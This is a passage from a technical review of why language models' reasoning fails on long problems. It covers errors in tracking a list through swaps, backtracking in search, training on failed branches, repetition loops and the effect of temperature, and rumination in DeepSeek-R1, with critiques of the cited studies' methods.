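| Items 1 and 2 | 1 3 4 2 5 | 1 3 4 2 5 | 1.00 |
| Items 2 and 3 | 1 4 2 3 5 | 1 4 3 2 5 | 0.50 |
| Items 3 and 4 | 1 4 3 2 5 | 1 4 2 3 5 | 1.00 |

The model has the wrong list after each of the last two swaps, but the score returns to 1.00 because the same four lists appear in both columns.

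The researchers also sorted 2,847 failed traces from all eight tasks by type of failure. Most were errors of tracking or execution. In 35%, the model put an item in the wrong place, and in 27% it chose a suitable step but carried it out incorrectly. It declared success too early in 21%, got stuck in a loop in 11%, and wrote impossible states in 6%.

The traces were fairly short. GPT-4o's averaged about 1,850 tokens, less than the smallest gap that Du and colleagues tested, so length alone is unlikely to be the main cause. Such a trace consists of many lists, each differing from the last in only two places, so a model can easily read an old list or mix up two items.

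#### An error rate that rises with each step

Guo and colleagues replace the constant risk in p^t with one that grows steadily along the trace. For GPT-4o, they estimate an error rate of 2% plus another 0.1 percentage points for each step. Adding up the risk over d steps gives a term that grows with d and another that grows with its square:

```
P(no mistake in d steps) ≈ exp(-0.02 × d - 0.0005 × d^2)
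```

At 30 steps, the exponent is −0.60 − 0.45 = −1.05, which gives a 35% chance of success. GPT-4o's actual accuracy was 34%. The predicted chance falls to 50% at about 22 steps, whereas with a constant error rate of 2% it would do so at about 35.

The rising rate fits GPT-4o's results much better than a constant one, but the researchers estimated it from accuracy on whole problems, not from errors at individual steps. Deeper problems also tend to use longer lists, so the risk might rise because there are more items to track, even if later steps are no riskier than early ones. Other tasks with a fixed amount of state had similar 50% points, but this doesn't show that their error rates rose similarly.

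Guo and colleagues suggest that attention spreads over more of the text as a trace grows, leaving less weight for the current state. In five models whose attention they could measure, it did spread, and accuracy was lower where it spread more. But both change as a trace gets longer, so the spread may not be what lowers accuracy. The researchers estimate that it accounts for only about 11% of the increase in the error rate. They also calculate that attention has a total capacity of about 18,000 bits, far more than the 44 the task needs for the order of a 16-item list.

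#### What fine-tuning changed

The main evidence for a ceiling comes from fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct traces of the shortest possible length, and its accuracy on problems deeper than 20 swaps rose by 0.9 points. They argue that it should have risen by at least 5 points if the model had only been choosing bad lengths for its reasoning.

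| Depth | Up to 10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 | Over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.5% | 61.2% | 27.7% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| After training | 92.7% | 64.9% | 29.3% | 16.9% | 6.6% |

The gain on short problems did not carry over to long ones. If training had lowered the fixed part of the error rate enough to produce the first gain, the formula would predict roughly 38% accuracy at depths of 21 to 30. A ceiling could explain the difference, or the model could have learned mainly to handle shorter lists. The result also comes from one small model with a modest amount of training, and the researchers say larger models and datasets are needed to tell a capacity limit from a lack of data.

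The 50% point rose with model size, from 20 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 28 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Guo and colleagues relate this to the width of the network, but note that the number of parameters predicts it equally well. The 50% point is only a rough guide to ability. The larger Llama had a higher 50% point than GPT-4o (28 versus 22), but GPT-4o was more accurate on problems deeper than 20 swaps (28.3% versus 24.6%).

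Models with the same basic architecture have completed much longer runs in other experiments. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 50% at 29 swaps, but Sinha and colleagues found that it could carry out more than 100 steps of their dictionary task in a single turn, and that GPT-5 could carry out over 2,100. In Apple's study, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes completed the 255 moves of the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. These results rule out a general limit of about 30 steps on exact state tracking. They don't show that the same models could make hundreds of arbitrary swaps, because a running total is easier to maintain than a list of 16 items, and Tower of Hanoi has a regular pattern.

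In the closest comparable experiment, He, Fan and colleagues' small transformers combined up to 128 rearrangements of five objects without error when they wrote down the result after each one. This task was easier than Guo and colleagues', with fewer objects and every rearrangement supplied, but it required the same kind of tracking for four times as many steps. With suitable training, then, transformers can track an exact arrangement for many more steps than Guo and colleagues' models did.

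## Backtracking: returning to an earlier choice in text

When a model keeps a running total or swaps items in a list, it always uses the newest version of the state. In a search, when a choice fails, the model has to return to an older version, because the newest one includes that choice and everything built on it. It also has to keep track of the fact that the choice failed.

### Depth-first search in a program and in prose

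The standard method is depth-first search. The searcher makes one choice after another until it either solves the problem or has no allowed choice left. In the second case, it returns to the most recent choice that still has an untried alternative. A program can do this in a few lines:

```
search(state):
    if state is a full solution:
        return state
    for each choice that the rules allow in state:
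        result = search(state with that choice added)
        if result is a solution:
            return result
    return "dead end"
```

The function calls itself for every choice it tries. The computer keeps the unfinished calls on a stack, each with its own state and its place in the list of choices. When a call returns "dead end", the computer restores the exact state of the previous call and moves on to the next choice, without repeating or missing any.

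A model that searches in prose has only its trace. In the seating puzzle, the sentence "Go back to Ann in 1, with 2 and 3 free" did the work of the stack. To write such a sentence, a model has to do four things, and it can fail at any of them:

| Task | How a program does it | How a model can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the dead end | The list of allowed choices runs out | It continues from an impossible state, or gives up on a good one |
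| Find the last open choice | It is on top of the stack | It goes back too far, or not far enough |
| Ignore the abandoned branch | The saved state doesn't contain it | It uses a value that belonged to the failed branch |
| Remember what it has tried | The loop keeps its place | It repeats a branch, or skips one |

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) gives examples of such failures from the traces of reasoning models. They include incorrect backtracking (restoring the wrong earlier state), state staleness (reasoning from an outdated state), state revisitation (returning to states already explored) and procedure omission (skipping part of the search). In one example, a model had to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8. It kept trying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 and got 19 every time.

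The number of times a model has to go back grows quickly with the number of choices at each level. A complete search of a tree with two choices at each of ten levels returns from a branch 2,046 times. With three choices at each level, it returns 88,572 times. If a model handled 99.9% of these returns correctly, it would have a 13% chance of finishing the first search without a mistake, and practically no chance of finishing the second without one.

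Many of these mistakes do no lasting harm, however. Repeating a branch wastes tokens, and skipping one matters only if it contained a solution. Lu and colleagues derive a formula for the chance of success when the only mistakes are skipped branches and the model has unlimited tokens. The tree has two choices at each level, a depth of d, and m solutions. The model explores each branch it should with probability q:

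```
P(success) = 1 - (1 - q^(d-1))^m
```

Here q^(d−1) is the chance that the model skips nothing on the way to one particular solution, and it fails only if it misses all m of them. With q at 95%, the formula gives these results:

| Depth | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 81% | 63% | 38% | 8% | 1% |
| Ten solutions | 100% | 100% | 99% | 57% | 6% |

On problems with ten solutions, this model would look almost perfect down to depth 20 and then seem to break down, although it skips branches at the same rate throughout. The formula probably overstates how deep the model can go before its results get worse, because it treats the solutions as independent. Neighbouring solutions share most of their branches, so skipping one branch can make the model miss several solutions.

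To test this, Lu and colleagues asked six reasoning models to list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items. As the number of possible orderings grew, the models found a smaller share of them. The share fell faster for the smaller models, but it also fell for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

This is weak evidence of poor searching, because a larger search also requires a longer answer. Seven different items have 5,040 orderings. At ten tokens each, the list alone would take over 50,000 tokens, but the open models in the study could write only 32,768. The researchers also ran the commercial models only once. The example traces are more convincing, but the researchers don't report how often each kind of failure occurred.

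### Word Search

Ding and colleagues tested backtracking with Word Search, a puzzle that requires no arithmetic. The model receives a grid of letters and a word, and has to give the positions of cells that spell it. Each cell must be next to the one before it, horizontally or vertically, and the path can't use a cell twice. They kept the grid the same size and made the word longer to force a deeper search.

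QwQ's accuracy fell almost in a straight line as the word got longer (R² = 0.961), and it struggled to solve the puzzle at all once the word reached about 20 letters. Under Lu and colleagues' formula, accuracy should decline exponentially when there is a single solution at increasing depth, but a gentle exponential curve is hard to tell from a straight line over such a short range.

QwQ repeats a lot of work in its traces. In one puzzle, the word began with T, K, K and J, and the model could go up or down from the first K to reach the second. The upward route led to a path that matched eight letters before the model got stuck, and the downward route reached the J. Later, the model proposed to "take a different route after the two Ks" but followed the downward route, which it had already tried at least twice. It never found the branch that led to the answer.

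To measure how widely QwQ searched, Ding and colleagues counted the distinct paths in each trace. A path counted if it had more than two cells, matched the start of the word, and was not part of a longer path in the same trace. The average was 4.9 paths per trace. They take this as a sign of too little exploration, but they don't say how many such paths the grids contained, and a grid with few false starts needs little exploration.

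Word Search also tests more than backtracking. The model reads the grid as a line of text and has to find each cell's neighbours in it. Longer words require more of these lookups and a longer answer, so some of the decline may come from misreading the grid. Misreading is a harder way to explain the repeated visits, since the model read those cells correctly and still went back to them.

Ding and colleagues had GPT-5 check QwQ's wrong answers across their whole benchmark for both retrieval and backtracking failures. It found backtracking failures in 89.2% of the traces and retrieval failures in 71.1%. At least 60% of the traces must therefore have had both, so the figures can't show which failure caused the wrong answer.

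The definition of a backtracking failure was also broad. It covered getting stuck on one stretch of reasoning and any failure to explore the alternatives adequately, and the second criterion fits almost any trace that ends without the right answer. The figure comes from one model's traces, classified by one model, and as with retrieval, there is no comparable figure for correct traces. The analysis supports the view that poor searching is common in QwQ's failures, but 89.2% is not a reliable estimate of the share of failures it causes.

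### Recognising a dead end and choosing the next move

A model might search badly because it can't tell when a position is hopeless, or because it can tell but makes the wrong move. *FineReason* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests these two skills separately on Sudoku, logic grid puzzles, the Game of 24 and graph colouring, where the solver has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. For each puzzle, the researchers used a program to explore the tree of possible positions and picked 500 of those positions.

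In the state-checking test, the model had to say whether a position could still lead to a solution. Guessing would be right half the time. In the state-transition test, the researchers told the model whether the position was solvable and asked for the next move. If it was solvable, the model had to make one move to a new solvable position. If it was a dead end, the model had to undo exactly one move. The prompt listed the positions already visited and some of the moves known to fail, so the model didn't have to remember them.

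| | o1: checking | o1: next move | o1: whole puzzle | GPT-4o: checking | GPT-4o: next move | GPT-4o: whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 81.0% | 70.2% | 0% | 52.4% | 38.8% | 0% |
| Graph colouring | 94.6% | 65.0% | 78.4% | 56.4% | 49.4% | 7.8% |
| Game of 24 | 97.4% | 86.6% | 54.1% | 82.6% | 23.0% | 15.3% |
| Logic grids | 88.8% | 77.6% | 45.7% | 52.4% | 10.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, identified only 6.4% of dead ends in Sudoku and treated nearly all the others as solvable. The reasoning model o1 identified 73.2%. Positions with more empty cells were harder to judge, probably because the model has to look further ahead to find the contradiction.

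In all four puzzles, choosing the next move was harder for o1 than checking, even though it had been told whether to go forward or back. In Sudoku, most models were much better at moving forward from a solvable position than at backing out of a dead end. The most common error for every model was failing to return to the previous position. Some went back several moves at once, and others went to some other wrong position.

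These errors might matter less in a real search than in the test. If the position before a dead end is hopeless too, going back two moves saves time, but the test counts it as a mistake. Reasoning models also often undid the bad move and immediately tried another, as a search normally would, but the test marks this wrong because it allows only one move at a time.

FineReason's scores on single moves also seem to be a poor guide to whether a model can solve whole puzzles. In graph colouring, o1 chose the right next move only 65% of the time, yet solved 78.4% of the puzzles. In the Game of 24, it did much better on single moves but solved only 54.1% of the puzzles. A model that makes good early choices can avoid most backtracking, and the test includes many positions that a good solver would never reach. FineReason is therefore stronger evidence that models have trouble going back one step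 when asked than that this trouble causes them to fail whole puzzles.

### Training with and without failed branches

Most written solutions leave out the failed attempts, so a model trained on them sees few examples of backtracking. Adding failed attempts to the training data might help. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* with small transformers trained from scratch on two puzzles, Countdown and Sudoku. In Countdown, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The Sudokus were hard, with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

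For each puzzle, they trained one model on full depth-first search traces, including the dead ends, and another on only the correct path from each trace. The Countdown models had 17 million parameters and the Sudoku models 38 million. The search program solved 57% of its 500,000 Countdown problems, so the second Countdown model trained on only the 285,000 it solved. On Sudoku, the program solved about 98%.

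At test time, the backtracking model wrote one long trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct model wrote many short solutions independently and succeeded if any was correct. To compare the two fairly, the researchers gave them the same number of arithmetic operations instead of the same number of tokens. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so one long trace takes more computation than several short ones with the same total length.

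On 200 new problems for each puzzle, the direct model did better at Countdown and the backtracking model did better at Sudoku, at every budget tested. The direct model had the advantage of a checker that picked out any correct answer among its attempts, yet it still lost at Sudoku.

The researchers trace the Countdown result partly to the training data. The backtracking model copied the search program closely, including its wasted effort, and tended to make many mistakes on the same problems where the program did. The direct model usually found the answer within ten attempts. Making the backtracking model larger, up to 144 million parameters, did not help at Countdown, because the 17-million-parameter version already nearly matched the program's success rate.

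Writing out every step also hurt performance. When Qin and colleagues left the last step of each branch out of the training traces, so that the model had to work that step out without writing it down, it solved 124 of 200 Countdown problems, up from 102. This was about as many as the direct model solved.

The puzzles seem to differ mainly in depth. A Countdown solution takes three steps, while a hard Sudoku has about 60 cells to fill. To test this, the researchers made Countdown deeper by joining two problems end to end, and Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells. The direct model's lead at Countdown shrank and sometimes reversed. The backtracking model's lead at Sudoku also shrank when the models were larger, but the result was unclear for smaller ones.

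This is probably because each direct attempt has to get every step right from the beginning, which becomes very unlikely on a deep problem. A model that backtracks can keep the correct part of its work and change only the rest. A model therefore needs to backtrack more on deeper problems, even though each extra level gives it more chances to backtrack badly. Longer traces also brought diminishing gains. Qin and colleagues suspect that the backtracking model loses track of which positions it has visited, but they did not test this.

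After reinforcement learning on problems it had already seen, the Countdown model solved nearly 70% of the test problems, compared with 57% for the program it had copied. It also made different mistakes from the program, so it had changed its way of searching. The direct model improved too, but only on its first attempt. Its later attempts became so similar to the first that making more of them hardly helped.

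*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) shows one way that training only on correct paths can go wrong. The researchers gave models equations that formed two chains, only one of which led to the variable they had to find. The training solutions took the right chain from the start without explaining why. The models learned to commit to one chain with high confidence, whether it was right or wrong. Reordering the equations could change their choice. When the researchers added a line to each training solution explaining why it took that chain, repeated attempts at a problem almost always included the right answer.

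#### Letting software restore the state

Another way to train backtracking is to have the model choose when and where to go back, and have a program carry out the return. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write one of three commands at each step: continue, finish, or backtrack to a numbered earlier step. When the model backtracks, the program cuts the text off at that step, which restores the earlier state as exactly as a stack would.

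To create the training examples, the researchers let the model explore from points along correct solutions. A checking program marked where each branch failed, and the researchers paired it with the correct point to return to. They compared the results with the same base models trained only on correct solutions:

| Task | Gain in problems solved |
|---|---|
| Finding a path through a hidden network | 72.7 points |
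| Small Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 17 points |
| Small Sudoku, hardest level | 18 points |
| Blocks World | 13 points |

The hidden network shows the largest gain because it is almost impossible to solve without backtracking. The model is shown only the moves available from its current position, so a sensible move can lead to a dead end several moves later. On the small Sudokus, which have only 16 cells, a model can more often avoid mistakes.

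If the failed branch is cut out, the model may make the same mistake again. Beresnev and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which the program leaves a short note about what failed and why. A model working in ordinary prose has the opposite problem, because it can't remove the full record of the failure from its context.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the software. A model trained only on correct solutions has never learned to go back, so the experiment tests the training and the exact restoration together. Training on dead ends may help even without such software. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on equal parts of school mathematics and their puzzle positions, and it scored 87.4% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 82.3% after the same amount of training on mathematics alone. In a smaller model, the score also rose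 with the share of unsolvable positions.

### Do failed branches cause wrong answers?

Traces that end in a wrong answer tend to contain more backtracking. Ding and colleagues had GPT-5 count how often QwQ went back and forth between wrong answers without making progress. On their easiest level, it found an average of 0.2 such episodes in successful traces and 1.03 in failed ones. But harder problems lead to both more false starts and more wrong answers, so a difference like this would appear even if the false starts did no harm. The failed traces were also much longer, which left more room for such episodes.

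*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) controlled for difficulty by comparing traces for the same question. Ten reasoning models answered 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 science questions, 16 times each. Another model then turned each trace into a diagram of its steps and marked the steps in abandoned branches. For every model, on both sets of questions, traces with a larger share of abandoned steps were more often wrong. This share predicted errors more consistently than trace length or the amount of checking did.

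Comparing traces for the same question still can't show whether failed branches cause wrong answers. A trace may contain many failed branches because the model misread the question at the start, in which case it would probably have ended in a wrong answer anyway. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) gives some support for this explanation. It splits the traces of a 7-billion-parameter model at the word "Alternatively", which often marks a new approach. When the first approach was wrong, final-answer accuracy was 40% lower on average. The gap was 43% on hard questions and 33% on easier ones, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. The model often failed to recover from a bad start, even though it tried other approaches.

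To test for cause and effect, Feng and colleagues took traces that had gone wrong, deleted a failed branch, and let the model continue. Accuracy rose by roughly 8% to 14%. Replacing the branch with a summary helped less. The question and the model were the same, so the abandoned text must have influenced what followed. This resembles the self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' running totals, but it happened within single traces from reasoning models, a case those experiments did not test.

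An improvement of this size leaves most of the wrong answers unexplained. Models still sometimes need to backtrack, since a model that has made a wrong choice can only get the right answer by going back. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) finds that both too much branching and too little are strongly associated with wrong answers. Two of the four common error patterns it describes are exploring too many alternatives from a single step and following one line of reasoning to a much deeper step with hardly any branching.

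#### Changing the first word

Another way to test the effect of backtracking is to make a model do more or less of it on the same question. Nguyen and colleagues found they could do this in smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output by choosing the first word of the trace. When the trace began with "Okay", the models tended to go back over earlier steps, with phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". When it began with "To", they usually went straight through to an answer.

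On four sets of mathematics problems, accuracy varied by up to 20% depending on the one word that began the trace, and response length varied by a factor of up to 5.8. Openings that triggered backtracking generally gave better results. The largest gain, up to 60%, came on sums in unusual number bases, where the models normally did too little checking.

For example, the researchers asked an 8-billion-parameter model to add 66 and 50 in base 7. By default, it worked out that it should write a 4 and carry a 1, but then left out the 4 and answered 116. When its trace began with "Okay", it converted the numbers to base 10, added them, and converted the result back. It then redid the sum directly in base 7, and got the correct answer, 146, both times.

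The gain came from doing the sum twice. The model never had to abandon a choice and return to an earlier state, so the result is better evidence for checking than for backtracking in a search. The first word also changed the length and style of the response. Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the size of the problems, so it is unclear whether forcing a model to backtrack more would slow its decline on larger ones.

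On simple factual questions, the same opening made the models worse. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was asked for the capital of Greece, it answered Athens at once if its trace began with "The". If the trace began with "Okay", the model mentioned Athens early on, went back and forth between Athens and Thessaloniki for several paragraphs, and then answered Thessaloniki.

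## Repetition: when a model keeps writing the same thing

A model that goes back and forth between Athens and Thessaloniki for several paragraphs is making no progress, but repeated text isn't always a fault. Some problems need nearly the same sentence hundreds of times. To find the parity of a long string, for example, a model might write:

> Digit 41 is 1, so the count is now odd. Digit 42 is 0, so it's still odd. Digit 43 is 1, so it's now even.

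This is ordinary iteration, in which the wording repeats but the state changes. Rechecking goes over a result that ought to stay the same, and is useful because sometimes it doesn't:

> 17 × 6 is 92. Let me check. 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, which makes 102. So it's 102, not 92.

In a loop, the model comes back to the same state with no new information, so it is likely to do the same thing again:

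> Chair 2 is free, so try Bob there. But Bob can't have chair 2. Which chairs are free? Chair 2 is free, so try Bob there. But Bob can't have chair 2.

It is hard to tell looping from harmless repetition by matching text. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as looping only if the same run of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. When they relaxed this to a run of 10 appearing 10 times, the share of responses counted as looping rose from 4% to 49% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They read some of the responses from their tests that only the looser rule had flagged, and nearly all were false alarms, such as a model reusing a long algebraic expression.

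### Which models loop

Looping depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At a temperature of zero, the choice involves no randomness. Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models the problems from two years of AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, and sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures.

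Every model looped at low temperatures, and smaller models looped more than larger ones from the same family. At temperature zero, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen looped 76% of the time, the 7-billion version 49% and the 32-billion version 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on traces from QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. If the smaller model had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities exactly, it would loop just as rarely, so the gap is good evidence that loops come partly from what a model has failed to learn.

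Most of the models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to its 20 hardest problems and 13% of its responses to its 20 easiest. The two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easier problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck announcing it, with sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text". This happens more often on problems they can solve.

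### When the next step is hard to learn

In one AIME problem, twelve letters are randomly grouped into six pairs, each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter word, and the six words are sorted alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the pairings correctly, but then kept repeating that each word consists of its two letters in order and never got further.

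Pipis and colleagues cut the trace off where the final loop began and had the student and the teacher each continue from there five times at temperature zero. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. They also sampled 50 longer continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 graded these and judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained an insight needed for the solution, compared with one of the student's.

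To study this in isolation, they trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters to walk through small networks. In each network, a single link leads from the start to a junction, where five branches begin. Each branch is four steps long, and one ends at the goal. The prompt lists all the links under random labels. Each move in the training walks has a 70% chance of going one step towards the goal and a 30% chance of jumping back to the start.

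Away from the junction there is only one way forward, which is easy to learn. At the junction, the model has to trace each branch through the list of links to find the one that reaches the goal, and it largely fails to learn this in training. Since it can't identify the correct branch, it splits the 70% evenly among the five, about 14% each. Jumping back only requires copying the label of the start, so that move keeps its 30% and becomes the most likely one. At temperature zero the model therefore jumps back, returns to the junction and jumps back again.

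In general, if the easy move has probability p and the model can't distinguish the right move from n − 1 others, each of the n gets (1 − p) / n. The model will loop at temperature zero when:

```
p > (1 - p) / n
```

With p at 30%, three branches are enough. In the experiment with five branches, the trained model reached the goal in only 5.5% of its walks at temperature zero, although choosing a branch at random would succeed 20% of the time. When the branches were only two steps long, the model learned in training to pick the right one and hardly looped.

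### Making the same mistake again

A model can also loop while trying to move forward. On another AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. Several times, it made the same mistake about the last digit, ran into a contradiction and started again.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this pattern by changing the training walks. Each walk now followed a random branch to its end and went back to the start if the goal wasn't there. A perfect learner would give each branch a 20% probability. The trained model's probabilities were slightly uneven and tended to favour the same branches on every visit to the start. At temperature zero, the model entered its most-visited branch nearly 12 times per walk on average and reached the goal in only 44% of walks.

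Self-conditioning, a model's tendency to repeat errors already in its context, can't fully explain this. At temperature zero the model never took its second choice of branch, so it had no record of that choice to copy. Yet its second choice was the same on 60% of consecutive visits to the junction. The loops disappeared when the researchers changed the training walks to favour untried branches.

Starting again helps only if the model finds the step that went wrong. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) prove this in *When Does In-Context Search Help?* for an idealised search in which the model picks one step as the cause of each failed attempt and becomes less likely to repeat that step. If it always picks a step in the second half of an n-step attempt, and every wrong start can continue in at least two ways, its chance of choosing the right first step stays the same for 2^(n/2) attempts. When n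 is 20, that is 1,024 attempts.

A loop can also strengthen itself once it has started. Pipis and colleagues added walks to the training data that only went back and forth between the start and the junction, at a rate of one in a thousand. The model trained on this mixture behaved normally at first, but the longer it looped, the closer its probability of jumping back came to 100%. Ordinary training text also contains some passages that repeat many times, which may be why real models become more likely to continue a repetition the longer it goes on.

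### What a higher temperature changes

Raising the temperature gives less likely moves a better chance. At temperature T, a model chooses each option with a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its probability at temperature 1. For a model that gives 30% to jumping back and 14% to each of five branches, this works out as follows:

| Temperature | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | Extremely high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
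| Jumps back to the start | 100% | 90% | 48% | 30% | 17% |
| Takes the right branch | 0% | 2% | 10% | 14% | 17% |

The model escapes the loop sooner at higher temperatures, but its probability of choosing the right branch never exceeds one in six. A model that had learned the training walks perfectly would choose that branch 70% of the time at temperature 1 and 100% of the time at temperature 0. Raising the temperature makes the model try more branches but doesn't teach it which one is right.

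The trained models behaved much like this. When the training walks sometimes tried wrong branches, the model reached the goal 72% of the time at temperature 1, and its walks were 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner, which would nearly always reach the goal. Raising the temperature helped much more for the model whose preferences were only slightly uneven, because there was little to correct. Its accuracy rose from 44% to about 99%, and at temperature 1 its walks were about as long as a perfect learner's.

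On AIME, higher temperatures removed most of the loops in the OpenThinker3 models, but these students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. This fits the idea that they had not learned which steps make progress, though other causes are hard to rule out because AIME traces are so complicated.

### Loops on tasks that invite them

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a test of 700 problems that seemed especially likely to cause loops. The problems are of seven kinds, including long division to hundreds of decimal places, Tower of Hanoi, and puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. They distinguish numerical loops, where a model repeats the same digits, from statement loops, where it repeats the same sentences. Statement loops were common in many reasoning models but rare in ordinary ones, while numerical loops occurred in every kind of model.

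They tested open models at three temperatures. These are the shares of responses with either kind of loop:

| Model | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92% | 62% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 76% | 56% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 67% | 50% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 29% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 31% | 19% |
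| Phi-4-reasoning | 53% | 41% | 48% |

Duan and colleagues conclude that looping is not significantly related to model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But the larger DeepSeek models looped less at every temperature, as they did on AIME, while the larger Qwen3 model did not. Larger size therefore seems to reduce looping in some families but to matter less than differences in training between families. With thinking switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, looped on only about 5% of the problems.

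Some of the recorded loops may not be failures of reasoning. One published sample problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The answer is exactly 9,999, so a correct response ends in 700 zeros. The researchers count more than 500 tokens of repeating digits as a loop, so they would count this correct response as one if the model writes one digit per token. Another sample asks for a path through a four-dimensional grid, where each step changes the sum of the coordinates by one and nearly every point whose sum is divisible by three is blocked. The path has to go from a sum of 0 to a sum of 36, but it can't get past a sum of 3, so no path exists. A model that keeps searching for one is failing to recognise that the problem is impossible, as the large River Crossing puzzles in Apple's study were.

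#### Repeated meaning before repeated text

Statement loops often begin before the wording repeats. Duan and colleagues averaged the network's internal activity over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 groups with similar activity. In their examples, the trace started to cycle through the same few groups while the sentences still differed, and only later repeated sentences verbatim. The early sentences in these loops were mostly expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, let me think differently" and "maybe I misread the problem".

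The researchers attribute the loops' persistence to attention. The models attended mainly to the very beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens, a V-shaped pattern. Once the recent text consists of repeats, the model attends mostly to those, which makes another repeat more likely. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers observed the attention without altering it. Attention to repeated text would also rise if something else kept the loop going, because repeats would make up more and more of the text.

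If meaning repeats first, it should be possible to predict a loop. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to give each sentence a score x for how much its internal activity resembled that of a loop. They then kept a running sum S, where r is the typical score in normal traces:

```
S_i = max(0, S_(i-1) + x_i - r)
```

A single suspicious sentence has little effect on the sum, but a long run of them pushes it up. The system raised an alarm when the sum stayed above a threshold for several sentences in a row. Across eight models, it warned of 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the text began to repeat. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal traces.

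The test set contained roughly equal numbers of looping and normal traces, which makes the method look more useful than it would be in practice. For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the method caught 76% of loops and wrongly flagged 28% of normal traces. If only one trace in ten looped, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

### Rumination in DeepSeek-R1

A model can also recheck its work excessively without falling into a strict loop. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) use the term "rumination" for when the model repeatedly returns to approaches it has already examined. One problem asked how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them want to sit together. R1 soon reached the correct answer, 720. It then tried fixing one person's seat, got 240, compared the two methods many times, and later also got 480.

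Researchers measured rumination by counting repeated five-word sequences in traces for mathematics problems. Repetition rose with problem difficulty and was somewhat higher in traces that ended in a wrong answer. But harder problems also produce longer traces, and longer texts usually repeat more phrases, whatever their subject. The count also can't distinguish rumination from useful checks or necessary iteration.

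One multiplication test varied problem size directly. R1 was always right on numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong on numbers of more than twelve. For sizes in between, its accuracy rose with the length of the trace up to a point, then fell considerably. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes a sharper split in the small model Nemotron-4B on hard problems. Its responses either finished within 2,000 tokens and were 88% accurate, or ran to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens and were almost never right.

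Marjanović and colleagues suggest that R1 sometimes takes a wrong approach early and keeps trying until it gives up. In those cases, the wrong approach would explain both the long trace and the wrong answer. In other traces, R1 finds the right answer but rejects it as it continues, so stopping sooner would have helped.

### Lingering near almost-correct answers

Some reasoning models write no trace. Instead, they pass a hidden state, a long list of numbers, through the same layers repeatedly until the answer stops changing. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) gave one such model the same puzzle many times, varied only the starting numbers, and mapped how many passes it needed to settle from each starting point.

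The map was smooth on easy puzzles but often fractal on hard ones, with detail at ever smaller scales, so a tiny change in the starting point could greatly delay the answer. The researchers decoded the hidden states of slow runs and found that the model had stayed near almost correct answers, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a maze route with a dead end. These states are saddle points, which attract the model from some directions and repel it in others, so it stays nearby for a while before moving on.

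Lai and colleagues describe this as a general property of reasoning models, but all their experiments used models with a recurrent hidden state. One was a small language model, but they studied its repeated internal passes, not a written chain of thought. A written trace grows with every token and records everything the model has tried, so it is unclear whether the same mathematics applies. They also excluded cases where fewer than 90% of the starting points led to the model's final answer, so the result explains why these models are sometimes slow, not why they get answers wrong.

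### How much of the decline loops can explain

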